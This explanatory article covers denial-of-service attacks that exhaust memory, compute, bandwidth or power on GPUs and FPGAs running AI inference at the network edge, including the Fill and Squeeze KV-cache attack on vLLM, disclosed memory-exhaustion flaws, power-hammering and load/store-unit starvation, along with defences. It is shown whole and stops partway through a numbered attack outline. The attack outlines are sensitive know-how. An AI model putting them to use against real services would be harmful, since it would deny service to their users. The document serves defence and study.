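# Denial-of-service attacks that exhaust GPUs and FPGAs running AI at the network edge

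## What is being attacked, and who could attack it?

A denial-of-service attack makes a computer system slow or unavailable to its legitimate users. The attacks described here target edge devices, which are computers that run an AI model near where the data is produced, such as a box at a road junction, a computer in a vehicle or a small server at a mobile-phone mast. On an edge device, a single accelerator chip often handles inference, which means running a trained model on new data to get an output. The chip may be a graphics processing unit (GPU), which does thousands of small calculations in parallel, or a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. The attacks work by resource exhaustion, which means using so much of the device's memory, processor time, bandwidth or power that too little remains for the model.

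*Survey of Attacks and Defenses on Edge-Deployed Neural Networks* (Isakov, Gadepally and colleagues, 2019) gives hard time limits as one reason for putting models on edge devices. A self-driving car cannot wait for a distant data centre to reply, so it has to carry enough computing power to run its models on board. An attacker who takes away some of that power can make the device too slow to serve its purpose.

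### Near edge and far edge

The European research project AI@EDGE gives a good picture of the hardware. It built a platform for running AI functions in and alongside 5G networks, and its last reporting period ended in December 2023, according to CORDIS's *A secure and reusable Artificial Intelligence platform for Edge computing*. The platform's intended uses included vehicles that pool what their sensors detect, and inspection of infrastructure from the air. *Security Issues of GPUs and FPGAs for AI-powered near & far Edge*, by Koumoutzelis, Avdikos and colleagues, lists the project's accelerators: an NVIDIA Tesla V100 GPU, a Jetson AGX and a Jetson Nano (small NVIDIA boards with a GPU and a CPU), two Alveo FPGA cards, a Versal FPGA board and two Zynq FPGA boards.

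The project sorted edge nodes into two tiers, near-edge server-class machines and far-edge embedded boards. In *LSTM acceleration with FPGA and GPU devices for edge computing applications*, Danopoulos, Stamoulias and colleagues (2022) ran the same small neural network for detecting network intrusions on both tiers.

| Device | Chip | Tier | Memory | Time for one inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla V100 | GPU | Near edge | 32 GB | 0.84 ms |
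| Jetson AGX Xavier | GPU | Far edge | 32 GB, shared with the CPU | 3.16 ms |
| Jetson Nano | GPU | Far edge | 4 GB, shared with the CPU | 8.30 ms |
| Alveo U280 | FPGA | Near edge | 32 GB plus 8 GB | 0.72 ms |
| Zynq ZCU104 | FPGA | Far edge | 2 GB | 1.18 ms |

The Jetson Nano took about ten times as long as the V100. With simplified arithmetic, the small FPGA, the ZCU104, came within a factor of two of the large one, the U280. But the same inference with full floating-point numbers took 444 ms on the ZCU104 and 3.4 ms on the U280, because the ZCU104 had too little circuitry to do as much in parallel.

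The V100 is a data-centre card that AI@EDGE put in an edge server, and measurements on it are a poor guide to how a Jetson behaves. The V100 draws up to 250 or 300 watts depending on the version, according to NVIDIA (2019), while the Jetson AGX Xavier comes with preset power limits of 10, 15 and 30 watts. Newer boards are closer to the V100 but still draw less power. NVIDIA rates its Jetson Thor modules at 40 to 130 watts, with up to 128 GB of memory.

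A data centre differs from all of these in scale and surroundings. NVIDIA's design for a 100-megawatt site has 40,000 GPUs in liquid-cooled racks, with 12 million gigabytes of memory in total. If one GPU there stalls, an operator can move its work to another, but a roadside box may have only one GPU.

Cooling at the edge depends heavily on the design of the enclosure. The V100 has no fan and relies on air that the server blows across it. The Thor modules come with a metal plate and heat pipe that carry heat away from the chip, but that heat still has to go somewhere. If it builds up, the chip lowers its clock speed, which is called thermal throttling. There may also be nobody nearby to notice. Danopoulos and colleagues describe processing at remote locations and "zero-touch management", in which software runs the network without technicians. If a device hangs so badly that the management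 software cannot reach it, someone presumably has to travel to the site.

### How a GPU runs a model

A program that uses a GPU starts on the CPU. NVIDIA's *Programming Model* describes the steps, which for a neural network go roughly like this:

1. The CPU places the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and the new input in memory that the GPU can read.
2. The CPU launches a kernel, which in this setting means a program that runs on the GPU and has nothing to do with the kernel of an operating system. A layer of the network typically needs one kernel or a few.
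3. The kernel starts many threads, often millions, in groups called thread blocks. The GPU assigns each block to one of its streaming multiprocessors (SMs), the repeated processing blocks that make up the chip.
4. A block waits until an SM has enough free registers and on-chip memory to hold it. Once it has started, it stays on that SM and in most cases runs to completion.
5. When the last kernel finishes, the CPU collects the result.

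Two programs on one GPU can therefore interfere with each other at several points. One program's blocks may occupy the SMs while the other's wait. All the SMs share a cache (a small, fast store for recently used data) and the main GPU memory behind it. The programs also compete for the CPU, because no kernel starts until the CPU launches it. In *Profiling Concurrent Vision Inference Workloads on NVIDIA Jetson*, Chakraborty, Tavernier and colleagues (2025) measured 20 to 100 microseconds per launch on a Jetson Orin Nano, an edge board. They found that these delays added up when several processes competed for the CPU.

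Jetson boards use unified memory, one physical memory that the CPU and GPU share, whereas a V100 has 32 GB to itself. Sharing memory avoids copying data back and forth, but an ordinary CPU program that uses a lot of memory can leave the GPU without enough.

### How an FPGA runs a model

On an FPGA, the model runs as a circuit. Engineers describe the calculation, and software tools turn the description into a bitstream, a file that configures the chip's logic elements, multipliers and small on-chip memories. Loading it sets the chip up as that circuit until someone loads another bitstream.

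Danopoulos and colleagues' intrusion detector, for example, runs an LSTM, a type of network that processes sequences and keeps a memory of earlier steps. An LSTM has to compute four sets of values at each step, so they built four engines that work in parallel. The circuit reads in weights from the board's main memory at the start of each layer and reuses the same hardware for the next. No computation has to wait for an SM, and the timing is steady as long as the memory and power supply keep up.

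On the ZCU104, this circuit used 56% of the general-purpose logic and 64% of the multipliers. On the larger U280, a comparable version used about 15% and 16%. With so much of an expensive card idle, its owner has a strong incentive to rent out the unused part, and a shared FPGA can be attacked in a way that a GPU cannot.

### Capacity, bandwidth and clocks

Memory capacity is how much data a device can hold, and memory bandwidth is how much data can move to and from that memory each second. The two vary independently. Jetson Thor comes with either 128 GB or 64 GB of memory, and both versions move 273 GB per second. NVIDIA's IGX Thor developer kit, also for edge use, pairs the 128 GB version with a separate graphics card that has less memory, 96 GB, but moves 1,792 GB per second.

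An attacker can exhaust either memory capacity or bandwidth. When capacity runs out, the next request for memory fails, often abruptly, whereas a bandwidth shortage only slows the work down.

How much longer depends on the model. NVIDIA's *GPU Performance Background User's Guide* gives a simple approximation for a GPU with plenty of parallel work:

time ≈ the larger of (bytes moved ÷ memory bandwidth) and (operations ÷ arithmetic rate)

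The guide's example is a layer with 1,024 inputs and 4,096 outputs, which has about 4.2 million weights, or 8.4 MB at two bytes each. For a single input, a V100 takes about 9 microseconds to fetch the weights and less than 0.1 microseconds to do the arithmetic, so it spends nearly all its time moving data. The smallest Jetson Orin Nano has 51 GB per second of bandwidth and would take about 165 microseconds for the fetch alone. With 512 inputs at once, the V100 spends longer on arithmetic than on fetching, because it uses each fetched weight 512 times. Edge devices often cannot wait to collect a batch that large, because each camera frame needs an answer before the next one arrives. This makes them more vulnerable to a shortage of bandwidth, though less so when they run convolutional image models, which reuse each weight many times across a picture.

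Power has a similar pair of terms that are easy to confuse. The power that a chip spends on switching its circuits is approximately

P = α × C × V² × f

where α is the share of the circuits that switch in each clock cycle, C is their electrical capacitance, V is the voltage and f is the clock frequency. Frequency scaling lowers f, and usually V with it. A cut of 20% in both reduces switching power by about half, and the chip keeps working at 80% of its former speed. Clock gating cuts the clock signal to one part of the chip, so that α drops to zero there. That part does no work at all until the clock returns, although some current still leaks through it, and the rest of the chip can carry on at full speed. As a defence, then, frequency scaling slows every program on the same clock, whereas clock gating could in principle stop only the offender.

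### How service fails

The mildest failure is a slowdown. Whether it does any harm depends on slack:

slack = deadline − finishing time

A camera that takes 30 frames a second produces one about every 33 ms. Suppose the device has to finish processing each frame before the next arrives. Chakraborty and colleagues ran YOLOv8n, a small model that finds objects in images, at about 210 images a second on a Jetson Orin Nano. That is a little under 5 ms per image, which leaves about 28 ms to spare, so an attacker would have to slow the model sevenfold before a frame came late. The older Jetson Nano managed about 20 images a second, or 50 ms each, which is 17 ms too long even without an attack. Unprocessed frames would pile up at ten a second unless the software dropped some.

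These are best-case figures. The test always kept an image waiting in the queue, so it left out delays in capturing and preparing images. The figures are also averages, but a safety system has to be fast enough even on its slowest frame.

A deadline miss is a result that arrives after the system needed it. Even a correct result can then be useless, as when a car detects a pedestrian it has already passed. In a crash, the inference program stops and gives no results until something restarts it. A forced restart is worse because it reboots the whole device and stops every other service on it. This can happen without an attack, as when Chakraborty and colleagues tried to run four copies of a larger image model on the Jetson Nano and the board ran out of memory and rebooted.

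### Four positions for an attacker

What an attacker can exhaust depends on where the attacker stands.

An attack could come from **a program on the device**, either malware or a legitimate application that the attacker has taken over. With ordinary permissions, the program can use CPU time and memory, which the CPU and GPU share on a Jetson. If the operating system lets it launch GPU kernels, it can also occupy the streaming multiprocessors.

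A **co-tenant** is another program or user sharing the same GPU or FPGA, usually with the operator's permission. Containers or virtual machines may keep it from reading other tenants' files and data, but it can still compete with them for shared resources such as streaming multiprocessors (SMs), cache, bandwidth and the power budget. This threat exists only where accelerators are shared, and it is less clear how common that is at the edge than in the cloud. Isakov and colleagues wrote in 2019 that edge devices typically serve a single user, though they expected that to change. Chakraborty and colleagues note that the software that assigns work to machines often gives each AI process its own GPU. AI@EDGE, however, aimed to let users download and run AI functions on request, on accelerators that could be shared over the network.

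**An attacker who can only send requests or inputs** has no code on the device and must go through a network interface or a sensor, such as a camera that processes whatever comes into view. The attacker can choose how many requests to send and what they contain, and so can affect how much work the device does. Isakov and colleagues argued that denial of service could only work against models whose running time depends on the data, because a plain feedforward network does the same calculations for every input. This is reasonable for inputs if the software around the network also does a fixed amount of work, but fixed computation does not protect against the first two attackers. ResNet50 is a feedforward network, yet each of its inference steps on the Jetson Orin Nano took roughly 30 times as long with four copies running, and 70 times as long with eight.

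One possible attacker is **a tenant who controls part of a shared FPGA**, loading a circuit into one region of the chip while other people's circuits run in the rest. The logic may be strictly separate, but the regions share a power supply. A hostile circuit can disturb that supply by drawing excessive, fast-changing power, a technique called power-hammering. Security software on the CPU can do little about this once the circuit is running, so protection depends largely on who may load a bitstream and what checks it has to pass.

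Isakov and colleagues also consider attackers who probe the circuit board or open the chip. These attackers matter a great deal for model theft but are less relevant to denial of service, since anyone with such access can unplug the device.

These attacks exhaust the GPU or FPGA, whereas network flooding, the best-known kind of denial of service, sends more traffic than the connection or the server's network software can handle and may well leave the GPU idle. A hostile program already on the device may send no traffic, so a filter that counts packets would miss it. An attacker who sends requests does use the network, but a modest number of requests that each need a lot of computation could have the same effect as a flood.

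The other related attack makes a model give wrong answers. Isakov and colleagues use the example of a burglar who wants to stop a smart camera from raising the alarm. The burglar could exhaust the camera's processor so that it never classifies the recording, or could wear something that leads the model to classify a person as background. The operator could notice missing or late results in the first case, but in the second the results arrive on time and look normal. Researchers have given the second kind of attack far more attention. In *Protecting On-Device AI Inference*, Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues (2026) reviewed 71 works on attacks and defences for models that run on the device, and found that about a third of the attack papers dealt with misleading inputs and another quarter with theft of the model.

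## What happens when the GPU's memory fills up?

The model's weights are usually the largest fixed item in memory during inference, and they take the same space whether the model is busy or idle. A model with 8 billion weights needs 16 GB at two bytes each, but rounding each weight to four bits reduces this to about 4 GB. Activations, the intermediate values that one layer passes to the next, usually need much less, and later layers can reuse their space. The software that runs the model also needs memory for its libraries and work buffers. In an April 2026 guide to fitting models on Jetson boards, NVIDIA warns that a heavy inference framework can add more than 2.7 GB before it loads any weights.

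For an image model, these items add up to a fairly predictable total. Chakraborty and colleagues found that each process on a Jetson allocates its own memory, so the total is roughly the number of processes times the size of the model plus two batches of images (one in progress and one waiting). The content of the images makes little difference. In *Hardware-Aware Characterization of Edge AI Inference under LLM-Driven Fault Injection*, Pasandideh, Azarafza and Rettberg (2026) ran three object-detection models on a Jetson Nano with more than 300,000 images degraded by simulated fog, blur, darkness and camera faults. All three models used less memory than in the baseline run. Those images were not designed to exhaust memory, so the test does not rule out an input that would. Still, an attacker could probably use up more memory by starting extra processes or enlarging the batches.

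In GPU memory, language models also store a KV cache, which holds intermediate results for every token (a word or piece of a word) in a conversation. The cache grows with each token the user sends or the model writes, so even ordinary use can fill the memory.

### How much memory a conversation takes

Each time a language model writes a token, it has to take account of all the earlier ones. To avoid recomputing them, it stores two lists of numbers per token, a key and a value, in each of its layers. Most models keep several such pairs per layer, one for each "KV head", and the length of each list is the head dimension. The memory per token is therefore

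bytes per token = 2 × layers × KV heads × head dimension × bytes per value

A typical model with about 8 billion weights has 32 layers, 8 KV heads and a head dimension of 128, and uses 16-bit (two-byte) numbers. Each token's keys and values therefore take up 2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 131,072 bytes. A conversation of 8,192 tokens, or roughly 6,000 English words, takes up exactly 1 GiB (1.07 GB).

On a small board, this is a large share of the remaining memory. According to NVIDIA, the firmware and operating system leave about 7.6 GB usable on an 8 GB Jetson Orin Nano, and system services take another 1.1 GB even without a graphical desktop. The table starts with the usable memory and subtracts 1.1 GB for system services and 4 GB for four-bit weights. For the 16 GB board, the starting figure is an assumed 15 GB.

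| Board | Framework overhead | Left for the KV cache | Conversations of 8,192 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 GB | Negligible | 2.5 GB | 2 |
| 8 GB | 2.7 GB | None | 0 |
| 16 GB | Negligible | 9.9 GB | 9 |
| 16 GB | 2.7 GB | 7.2 GB | 6 |

These are upper limits, because activations and other applications need space too. In an NVIDIA example, a small talking robot uses a model with 2 billion weights to interpret images. At 16 bits per weight, that model alone took 6.6 GB, and the full set of programs did not fit on the 8 GB board. With four-bit weights and a lighter framework, everything, including speech recognition and a synthetic voice, ran in 4.5 GB. That left about 3 GB, which one other application could use up.

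### When an allocation fails

Suppose a program on an edge server with a separate graphics card tries to allocate 2 GB of GPU memory when the card has only 1 GB free. The GPU driver returns an error, and existing allocations, including those of other programs, stay in place. If the program handles the error, the service drops one request and keeps running. Otherwise, the program usually exits, and the driver releases all of its GPU memory, including the memory that held the model's weights.

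A supervising program will normally restart the service, which has to load its weights again. Reading 16 GB from a drive at 2 GB per second takes 8 seconds, during which a camera running at 30 frames per second produces 240 frames. If a hostile program has allocated the freed memory, the weights no longer fit and the restart fails.

Some programs allocate memory in a way that lets the driver move data between the GPU's memory and the CPU's as needed. When the GPU's memory is full, these programs slow down instead of failing to get more memory, because data has to repeatedly cross the comparatively slow link to the CPU.

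A Jetson's GPU shares memory with the CPU, so it has no separate system memory to use when that memory fills up. NVIDIA's *CUDA for Tegra* explains how to estimate how much the GPU can allocate. Linux can move data belonging to CPU programs into swap space, which is usually on a storage drive, and give the freed memory to the GPU. If CPU programs hold 2 GB on an 8 GB board with 4 GB of free swap, the GPU's estimated limit is the full 8 GB. With only 1 GB of free swap, the limit is 7 GB. In practice, the board would become unusable before the GPU reached its limit, because the operating system needs to keep some of its data in memory to run.

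An exhausted allocation on such a board goes roughly like this:

1. Free memory runs low. Linux discards cached copies of files, then moves less-used data from CPU programs into swap.
2. A CPU program needs some of that data and has to wait while Linux fetches it. If this is the program that reads the camera or launches the GPU's kernels, results come late even though the GPU may be idle.
3. Swap fills up too. The next GPU allocation fails with an error, or Linux itself runs out of room and its out-of-memory killer ends a process to free some.
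4. The killer generally favours processes that hold a lot of memory, so it may end the inference server and leave the attacker's program running.
5. The inference server restarts and reloads its weights, often from slow storage. At 100 MB per second, 4 GB takes 40 seconds.

The out-of-memory killer does not always keep the device running. Chakraborty and colleagues' Jetson Nano rebooted, although the same board safely ran four copies of the smaller ResNet50.

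Filling unified memory does more damage than filling a graphics card's memory. When a graphics card's memory fills up in a server, Linux still has its own memory, and an operator can log in and stop the offending program. On a Jetson, the login service, the network software and any monitoring tool all use the same memory that has run out.

Free-memory readings are an unreliable warning that a GPU is running out of memory. NVIDIA notes that the standard query for free GPU memory ignores swap, so it can understate how much a Jetson's GPU could still allocate. Readings also seem to overstate it sometimes. In a forum post, *OOM Error Running canary-1b-v2 on Jetson AGX Orin (Memory Not Actually Full)*, a user describes allocations that failed on a 64 GB board while the monitor showed free memory, though it is unclear why. Seeed Studio's *JetPack 7.2 Memory Optimization*, a guide from a company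 that sells Jetson-based computers, recommends looking at available memory, use per process and peak use together.

### Fill and Squeeze

Many frameworks for serving language models avoid failed GPU allocations by reserving most of the GPU's memory at startup and managing the KV cache themselves. When the cache fills up, requests wait, but nothing crashes. *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack called Fill and Squeeze that makes other users wait a very long time.

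The researchers tested the attack on their own isolated server with eight NVIDIA L40S data-centre GPUs, each with 48 GB of memory. The main experiments used one GPU. The server ran vLLM, a widely used open-source framework, and allowed it 90% of the GPU's memory for weights and cache. The attacker was an ordinary customer who could send requests and time the replies but not see inside the server.

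Wang and colleagues began by showing that earlier attacks, which used prompts that induce very long outputs to hold up other users, barely delayed them. Even when half to three quarters of the requests were malicious, other users waited only 3% to 5.7% longer for the first token of their answer. This is because the server uses continuous batching, admitting a new request as soon as any running one finishes, so a short request need not wait for a long one. Each later token took about 7% longer because the GPU has to read the cached data of every active conversation at each step.

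That protection works only while the cache has free space. By default, vLLM admits requests in order of arrival. If the first request in the queue needs more cache than is free, it waits, and so do all the requests behind it, including those that would fit. The "fill" stage of the attack causes this by sending requests that occupy a lot of cache.

The "squeeze" stage targets conversations already in progress. When they grow to need more cache than is available, vLLM suspends the one it admitted most recently. Recent versions discard that conversation's cache and later recompute it from the beginning. An attacker who keeps the server close to its limit can trigger this repeatedly with small additions. The computation needed grows with up to the square of the conversation's length, so a small request can force a lot of computation. Wang and colleagues describe this quadratic growth as an upper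 bound, since common optimisations reduce the actual amount.

The table gives averages for the other users over five runs, with the attacker sending plain-language prompts.

| Model | Wait for first token, normal | Wait for first token, under attack | Slowdown | Time per later token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.15 s | 11.05 s | 75× | 35 → 194 ms |
| Gemma3-12B | 0.13 s | 97.83 s | 742× | 68 → 244 ms |
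| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.08 s | 5.31 s | 68× | 38 → 90 ms |

Some requests waited far longer than average. On Qwen3-8B, 1% of requests waited about 400 seconds or more. Prompts that trigger extended reasoning raised the average waits further, to 36, 105 and 16 seconds. Each run cost the attacker less than a dollar at the prices Wang and colleagues assumed.

The attack did not always need elaborate timing to do damage. On the DeepSeek model, a simpler attack that sent long-running requests at fixed intervals caused an average wait of 13.3 seconds, more than twice the figure in the table. In another test, on Qwen3-8B, the attack skipped the fill stage and sent only small requests, and other users saw no extra wait for their first token. These results suggest that a defence should focus on preventing any one party from filling the cache, whatever method it uses.

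Adding GPUs also helped. Wang and colleagues kept the attack's strength constant and spread the model over two, four and then eight GPUs. The wait for a first token fell sharply when the number of GPUs rose from two to four. With eight, the attack no longer worked, because the cache was large enough to keep accepting ordinary users' requests.

### What would carry over to an edge server

The result applies most directly to a near-edge server with one large GPU, several users and vLLM in its default configuration, because the main test used a similar setup. The exact slowdowns would vary with the GPU, the model and the traffic.

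The cache fills much sooner on smaller devices. By the calculation above, an L40S holding 16 GB of weights has about 27 GB left for the cache, enough for 25 conversations of 8,192 tokens, while the 8 GB board has room for two. Ordinary traffic also helps fill the cache. When Wang and colleagues replayed patterns from real traffic logs, the attack cost about 40% less at busy times. The owner of a roadside device cannot respond by spreading the model over eight GPUs.

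Recovery would probably be harder as well. Some frameworks can move a suspended conversation's cache to the CPU's memory instead of discarding it. On a Jetson that frees nothing, because the CPU and GPU share the same memory. The board would have to write the cache to storage or recompute it on its much slower GPU.

Other parts of the attack do not carry over to edge devices. A robot that runs a language model only for itself has no other users to delay, and a lightweight framework may reserve a fixed cache for each conversation when it starts. An attacker could also find it difficult to estimate how full the cache is from the timing of replies. The attacker's estimator came from a matching copy of the target system, and Wang and colleagues do not suggest that one estimator would work across different hardware. However, an attacker could still fill a cache that holds two conversations without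 an estimator.

### Flaws in inference servers

Fill and Squeeze works against a server that is running as designed. In 2026 the developers of vLLM and of NVIDIA's Triton Inference Server also disclosed bugs that let an attacker exhaust memory with very little traffic.

A vLLM flaw published in April let an attacker with no login fill the host's CPU memory at gigabytes per second with a single request, until the operating system killed the server. Meanwhile, the server answered no other requests, including health checks, according to the maintainers' advisory, *GHSA-3mwp-wvh9-7528*, as reproduced in OSV, a public database of software flaws. The memory ran out before the request reached the GPU queue, so careful management of the KV cache would not have helped. Version 0.19.0 fixed the flaw.

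The same version of vLLM had another flaw. It limited the size of the compressed audio files that users could upload for transcription, but not the size of the decoded sound. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3404* (2026), one upload within the limit could take about 14.9 GB of memory. The server in the Fill and Squeeze tests had 1 TB of CPU memory, so it could have handled dozens of such uploads. A single upload would need nearly twice the total memory of an 8 GB Jetson. A pre-release of version 0.23.1 fixed the flaw, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-54233* (2026).

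Triton's flaws appear similar, although NVIDIA published less about them. In versions before 26.02, an attacker on the network could crash the server without logging in by making it allocate too much memory. MITRE's *CVE-2026-24146* (2026), the entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, rates this flaw's severity at 7.5 out of 10 and listed no known exploitation when published in April. Later entries describe allocation without limits in versions up to 26.05 (MITRE's *CVE-2026-47628*) and memory the server failed to release after use (*CVE-2026-47482* (2026), from INCIBE, Spain's cybersecurity institute).

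None of these records includes a test on an edge device. Updating the software fixes each known flaw, but updates may take a long time to reach remote devices. More flaws are likely to remain, since several similar errors appeared within a few months.

### Memory limits and preallocation

Linux can cap the memory of a process or a container. A cap would not have prevented the vLLM crashes, but it could have kept the rest of the device running. On a Jetson, the operator needs to check whether the cap covers GPU buffers as well as ordinary process memory. Both come out of the same pool, but NVIDIA's guide uses a separate tool to measure each. If the cap counts only ordinary memory, a hostile program could still use up the board's memory by allocating GPU buffers.

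The 90% setting in the Fill and Squeeze tests is a different kind of limit, because vLLM applies it to itself. A hostile program would ignore such a setting. Some data-centre GPUs can enforce a division of memory in hardware, but on other devices the operator depends on the driver and the operating system to enforce it.

A program with a brief, legitimate need for more memory fails when it reaches its cap, even if the device has plenty free. Per-process caps also don't protect against Fill and Squeeze, because all the users' requests run inside the same server process.

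Preallocation means claiming the memory for weights, buffers and cache when the service starts. A program that starts later cannot take that memory, and if the model does not fit, the operator finds out at installation rather than during an attack. NVIDIA's *GPU Memory Carveout Configuration and Tuning (CUDA and Graphics)* describes a version of preallocation that sets aside a fixed block of memory for the GPU on an automotive platform. It recommends measuring peak use under a realistic workload and making the block large enough for all GPU programs running at once.

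Memory reserved for peak use is unavailable for anything else the rest of the time, which is a considerable drawback on an 8 GB board. All programs that use the GPU also share the reserved block, so one of them could still exhaust it and leave the others short of memory. When a server crashes, the memory it claimed is released, and another program may take it before the server restarts unless the system keeps it free.

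### Request caps and admission control

Caps on individual requests are the most direct way to address the vLLM flaws, provided the server applies them early enough. Another advisory, OSV's *GHSA-v82g-2437-67m2*, describes a version that checked the size of an upload only after reading the whole file into memory, which was too late to limit memory use.

vLLM now limits decoded data too. vLLM's *Security* guide gives default maximums of 256 MiB for decoded audio, about 680 MB for a typical colour image and 2 GiB for inputs that a client has already converted into the model's internal numerical form. These defaults suit a large server. On a board with 7.6 GB of usable memory, a single input at the 2 GiB limit would take more than a quarter of it, so an edge operator should set lower values. The cost falls on people with unusually large inputs, such as a long recording, who have to split them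 up.

A cap on the length of conversations does the same for the KV cache. Together with a limit on how many conversations run at once, it can guarantee that the cache never overflows:

conversations admitted × maximum tokens each × bytes per token ≤ size of the KV cache

With 2.5 GB of cache, the example model can serve two conversations of up to 8,192 tokens or four of up to 4,096. Enforcing such a limit is a form of admission control, which means deciding whether to accept a request before starting work on it. The server then never has to suspend a running conversation to free memory. But it reserves space for the longest possible answer, and most answers are much shorter, so with the two-conversation limit it may turn away a third user while the cache is almost empty.

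Reserving memory in advance protects the conversations already running, but it also makes it easier for an attacker to shut out new ones. SGLang, another serving framework, counts up to 4,096 future tokens against its budget for each request it admits. When Wang and colleagues tested attacks on SGLang, the best of the simpler ones matched or beat their own Fill and Squeeze attack on two of the three models. It caused average waits of 267 seconds on Gemma3-12B and 58 on the DeepSeek model, compared with 212 and 55 for Fill and Squeeze. On Qwen3-8B, Fill and Squeeze caused an average wait of 42 seconds, compared with 13 for the best simpler attack.

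The operator therefore also needs to limit how much of the cache each user can hold. Wang and colleagues argue that a quota below the point of saturation would keep any one party from filling the cache, but only if the server can tell users apart. An attacker with several accounts can get around a per-account quota. This may be easier to prevent at the edge, where the clients could be a known set of vehicles or cameras with credentials from the operator. vLLM's built-in key check is not enough, because vLLM's guide warns that some routes into the server bypass it. The guide recommends a separate gateway in front of the server to check identities and limit request rates. With a quota, an honest user with a long document may have to wait or shorten it even when nobody else is using the device.

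The server can also avoid most of the blocking by skipping a request that does not fit and admitting a smaller one behind it. But a steady stream of small requests could then keep a large one waiting indefinitely, which would again harm honest users with long documents. Users whose requests had already been admitted would still get their tokens slowly while the cache stayed nearly full. Wang and colleagues reasoned through these defences but left a larger evaluation to future work, so there is little evidence yet of how well the defences work under attack, and none from an edge device.

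When a request has a deadline, refusing it immediately is often better than queuing it. A client that receives a refusal within a few milliseconds can switch to a smaller model or a fixed safe response. In the Gemma3-12B test, users waited an average of more than a minute and a half for the first token.

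## How can a competing program slow inference without filling the memory?

A program that uses very little memory can still make a model miss its deadlines by competing with it for time on the GPU and CPU, for the units inside a streaming multiprocessor (SM), and for shared cache and memory bandwidth. The attacker needs code running on the device, either as malware or as a co-tenant. The device may report no error, because every program keeps running, only more slowly.

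### Turns on the GPU and the CPU

Separate processes usually take turns on an NVIDIA GPU, and each gets the whole chip for a short time. If n processes always have work ready and their turns are equal, then

time per inference ≈ n × time with the GPU to itself

YOLOv8n on a Jetson Orin Nano can slow down about sevenfold and still process 30 frames per second. By this formula, an attacker would need about six busy processes to slow it that much, so limiting how many GPU processes each user can start would help.

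The formula can be roughly right on average and still miss the worst cases, which matter more than the average to a system with deadlines. *COOK Access Control on an embedded Volta GPU* (2024) reports tests of non-hostile programs on an embedded GPU of the same generation as the V100. Two programs running together slowed down by slightly more than a factor of two, but some individual kernels slowed down much more. In a matrix-multiplication test, the slowest kernel took 5.5 times as long as normal. In another test, fewer than 0.5% of kernels took more than ten times as long, but the slowest took 1,200 times as long.

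Processes also need turns on the CPU, which launches the GPU's kernels. This helps explain why ResNet50's inference steps took about 30 times as long with four copies running on the Jetson Orin Nano, when equal turns on the GPU would account for only a factor of four. The board has six CPU cores, but only three handled the heavy work. With four or more processes, the operating system kept interrupting one to run another. Chakraborty and colleagues found that each interruption typically blocked a process for 1 to 2 ms, as long as a whole inference step takes on an idle board. Processes also moved between cores and lost the data they had cached on the previous core.

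These factors are rough, because the measuring software halved the number of images processed. On the older Jetson Nano, four copies only about doubled the time per step. Still, the result suggests that a hostile program could delay inference by keeping the CPU busy, without using the GPU. On Linux, the operator can partly remedy this by giving the inference process real-time priority, which lets it interrupt ordinary programs as soon as it has something to do.

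### Roadside video on a shared GPU

The most direct demonstration of how a competing GPU program affects a vision service comes from *Hidden Risks of Unmonitored GPUs in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (Puspa and Chowdhury, 2026). Puspa and Chowdhury ran the YOLOv8 object detector on several video streams at once, using a desktop PC with an NVIDIA RTX 4060 graphics card and 32 GB of CPU memory. The streams were 10-minute traffic recordings at 1920 × 1080 pixels from a roadside camera on the Clemson University campus in South Carolina.

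Partway through a run of about 500 seconds, a second program started and continuously launched heavy computations. It had no contact with the detector but used the same SMs and memory bandwidth.

| | Detector alone | With the competing program |
|---|---|---|
| Frames processed per second | About 119 | About 31 |
| GPU utilisation | Moderate | Nearly 100% |
| GPU temperature | 34 °C at the start, then rising | 73–74 °C |

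The frame rate dropped immediately and stayed at about a quarter of its normal level. Nothing crashed, and the system reported no fault. When the competing program stopped, the frame rate returned to normal and the card cooled quickly.

Heat probably did not cause the slowdown, because the frame rate fell at once and then held steady while the temperature was still climbing. Puspa and Chowdhury warn that such a load could cause thermal throttling on a device with limited cooling, but they did not demonstrate this. The detector was already warming the card before the competing program started, so that program did not cause all of the rise from 34 °C.

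The detector did worse than it would have if the two processes had taken equal turns, which would have left it at least half the GPU's time. This is possibly because a detector often has no kernel ready, for instance while the CPU prepares the next image. The GPU then switches to the competitor, and the detector has to wait for that turn to end. Competition for memory bandwidth may also have contributed, but the experiment did not separate the two effects.

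To see what these rates would mean at a junction, suppose that three cameras each supply 30 frames per second, or 90 in total, and that 119 and 31 are totals for all streams. Normally the device can process 29 more frames per second than it receives. Under the competing load it falls behind:

growth of backlog = 90 − 31 = 59 frames per second

After one minute, 3,540 frames are waiting. A frame that arrives then waits almost two minutes to be processed, by which time any pedestrian in it has crossed the road. Even if the competing program stops at that moment, the device needs another two minutes to catch up, because it clears only 29 frames of backlog per second.

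Software that drops old frames avoids the backlog but processes only about 10 frames per second from each camera instead of 30. A car at 50 km/h then moves about 1.3 metres between processed frames, up from less than half a metre. Many traffic-counting systems could tolerate this, but a collision-warning system has less time to react.

The experiment provides limited evidence about edge devices because it used an RTX 4060, a desktop card with its own memory and a desktop computer's cooling. Puspa and Chowdhury also designed the second program to represent unmanaged GPU use in general rather than a specific attack. They recommend repeating the test on embedded GPUs. On a Jetson, the same program would also compete with the CPU for memory, so the effect could be larger, but its size can't be estimated from these results.

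### Starvation inside a streaming multiprocessor

A GPU utilisation reading near 100% means only that some kernel was running almost all the time. Much of the hardware inside the SMs may still be idle. In Chakraborty and colleagues' tests on the Jetson Orin Nano, the SMs issued instructions in only about 25% of clock cycles on average, even when the GPU appeared fully busy. For much of the remaining time, threads were waiting for data or for another part of the chip. A second program that uses those idle cycles may still slow the first if it needs the unit that the first is waiting for.

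One such unit is the load/store unit, which handles almost every instruction that reads or writes memory. Each SM runs its threads in groups of 32, called warps, whose threads carry out the same instruction together. An SM on a recent NVIDIA GPU has four sections, and each section has its own scheduler to choose which warp goes next. In *Dissecting the GPU Load/Store Unit and Exposing Its Security Risks*, Han and Talbot (2026) found that a single warp can keep another program's warps waiting for a very long time. In outline, it happens like this:

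1. The attacker's warp starts first and issues memory reads without a pause, which keeps the load/store unit full.
2. The victim's kernel starts later, and one of its warps lands in the same section of the SM.
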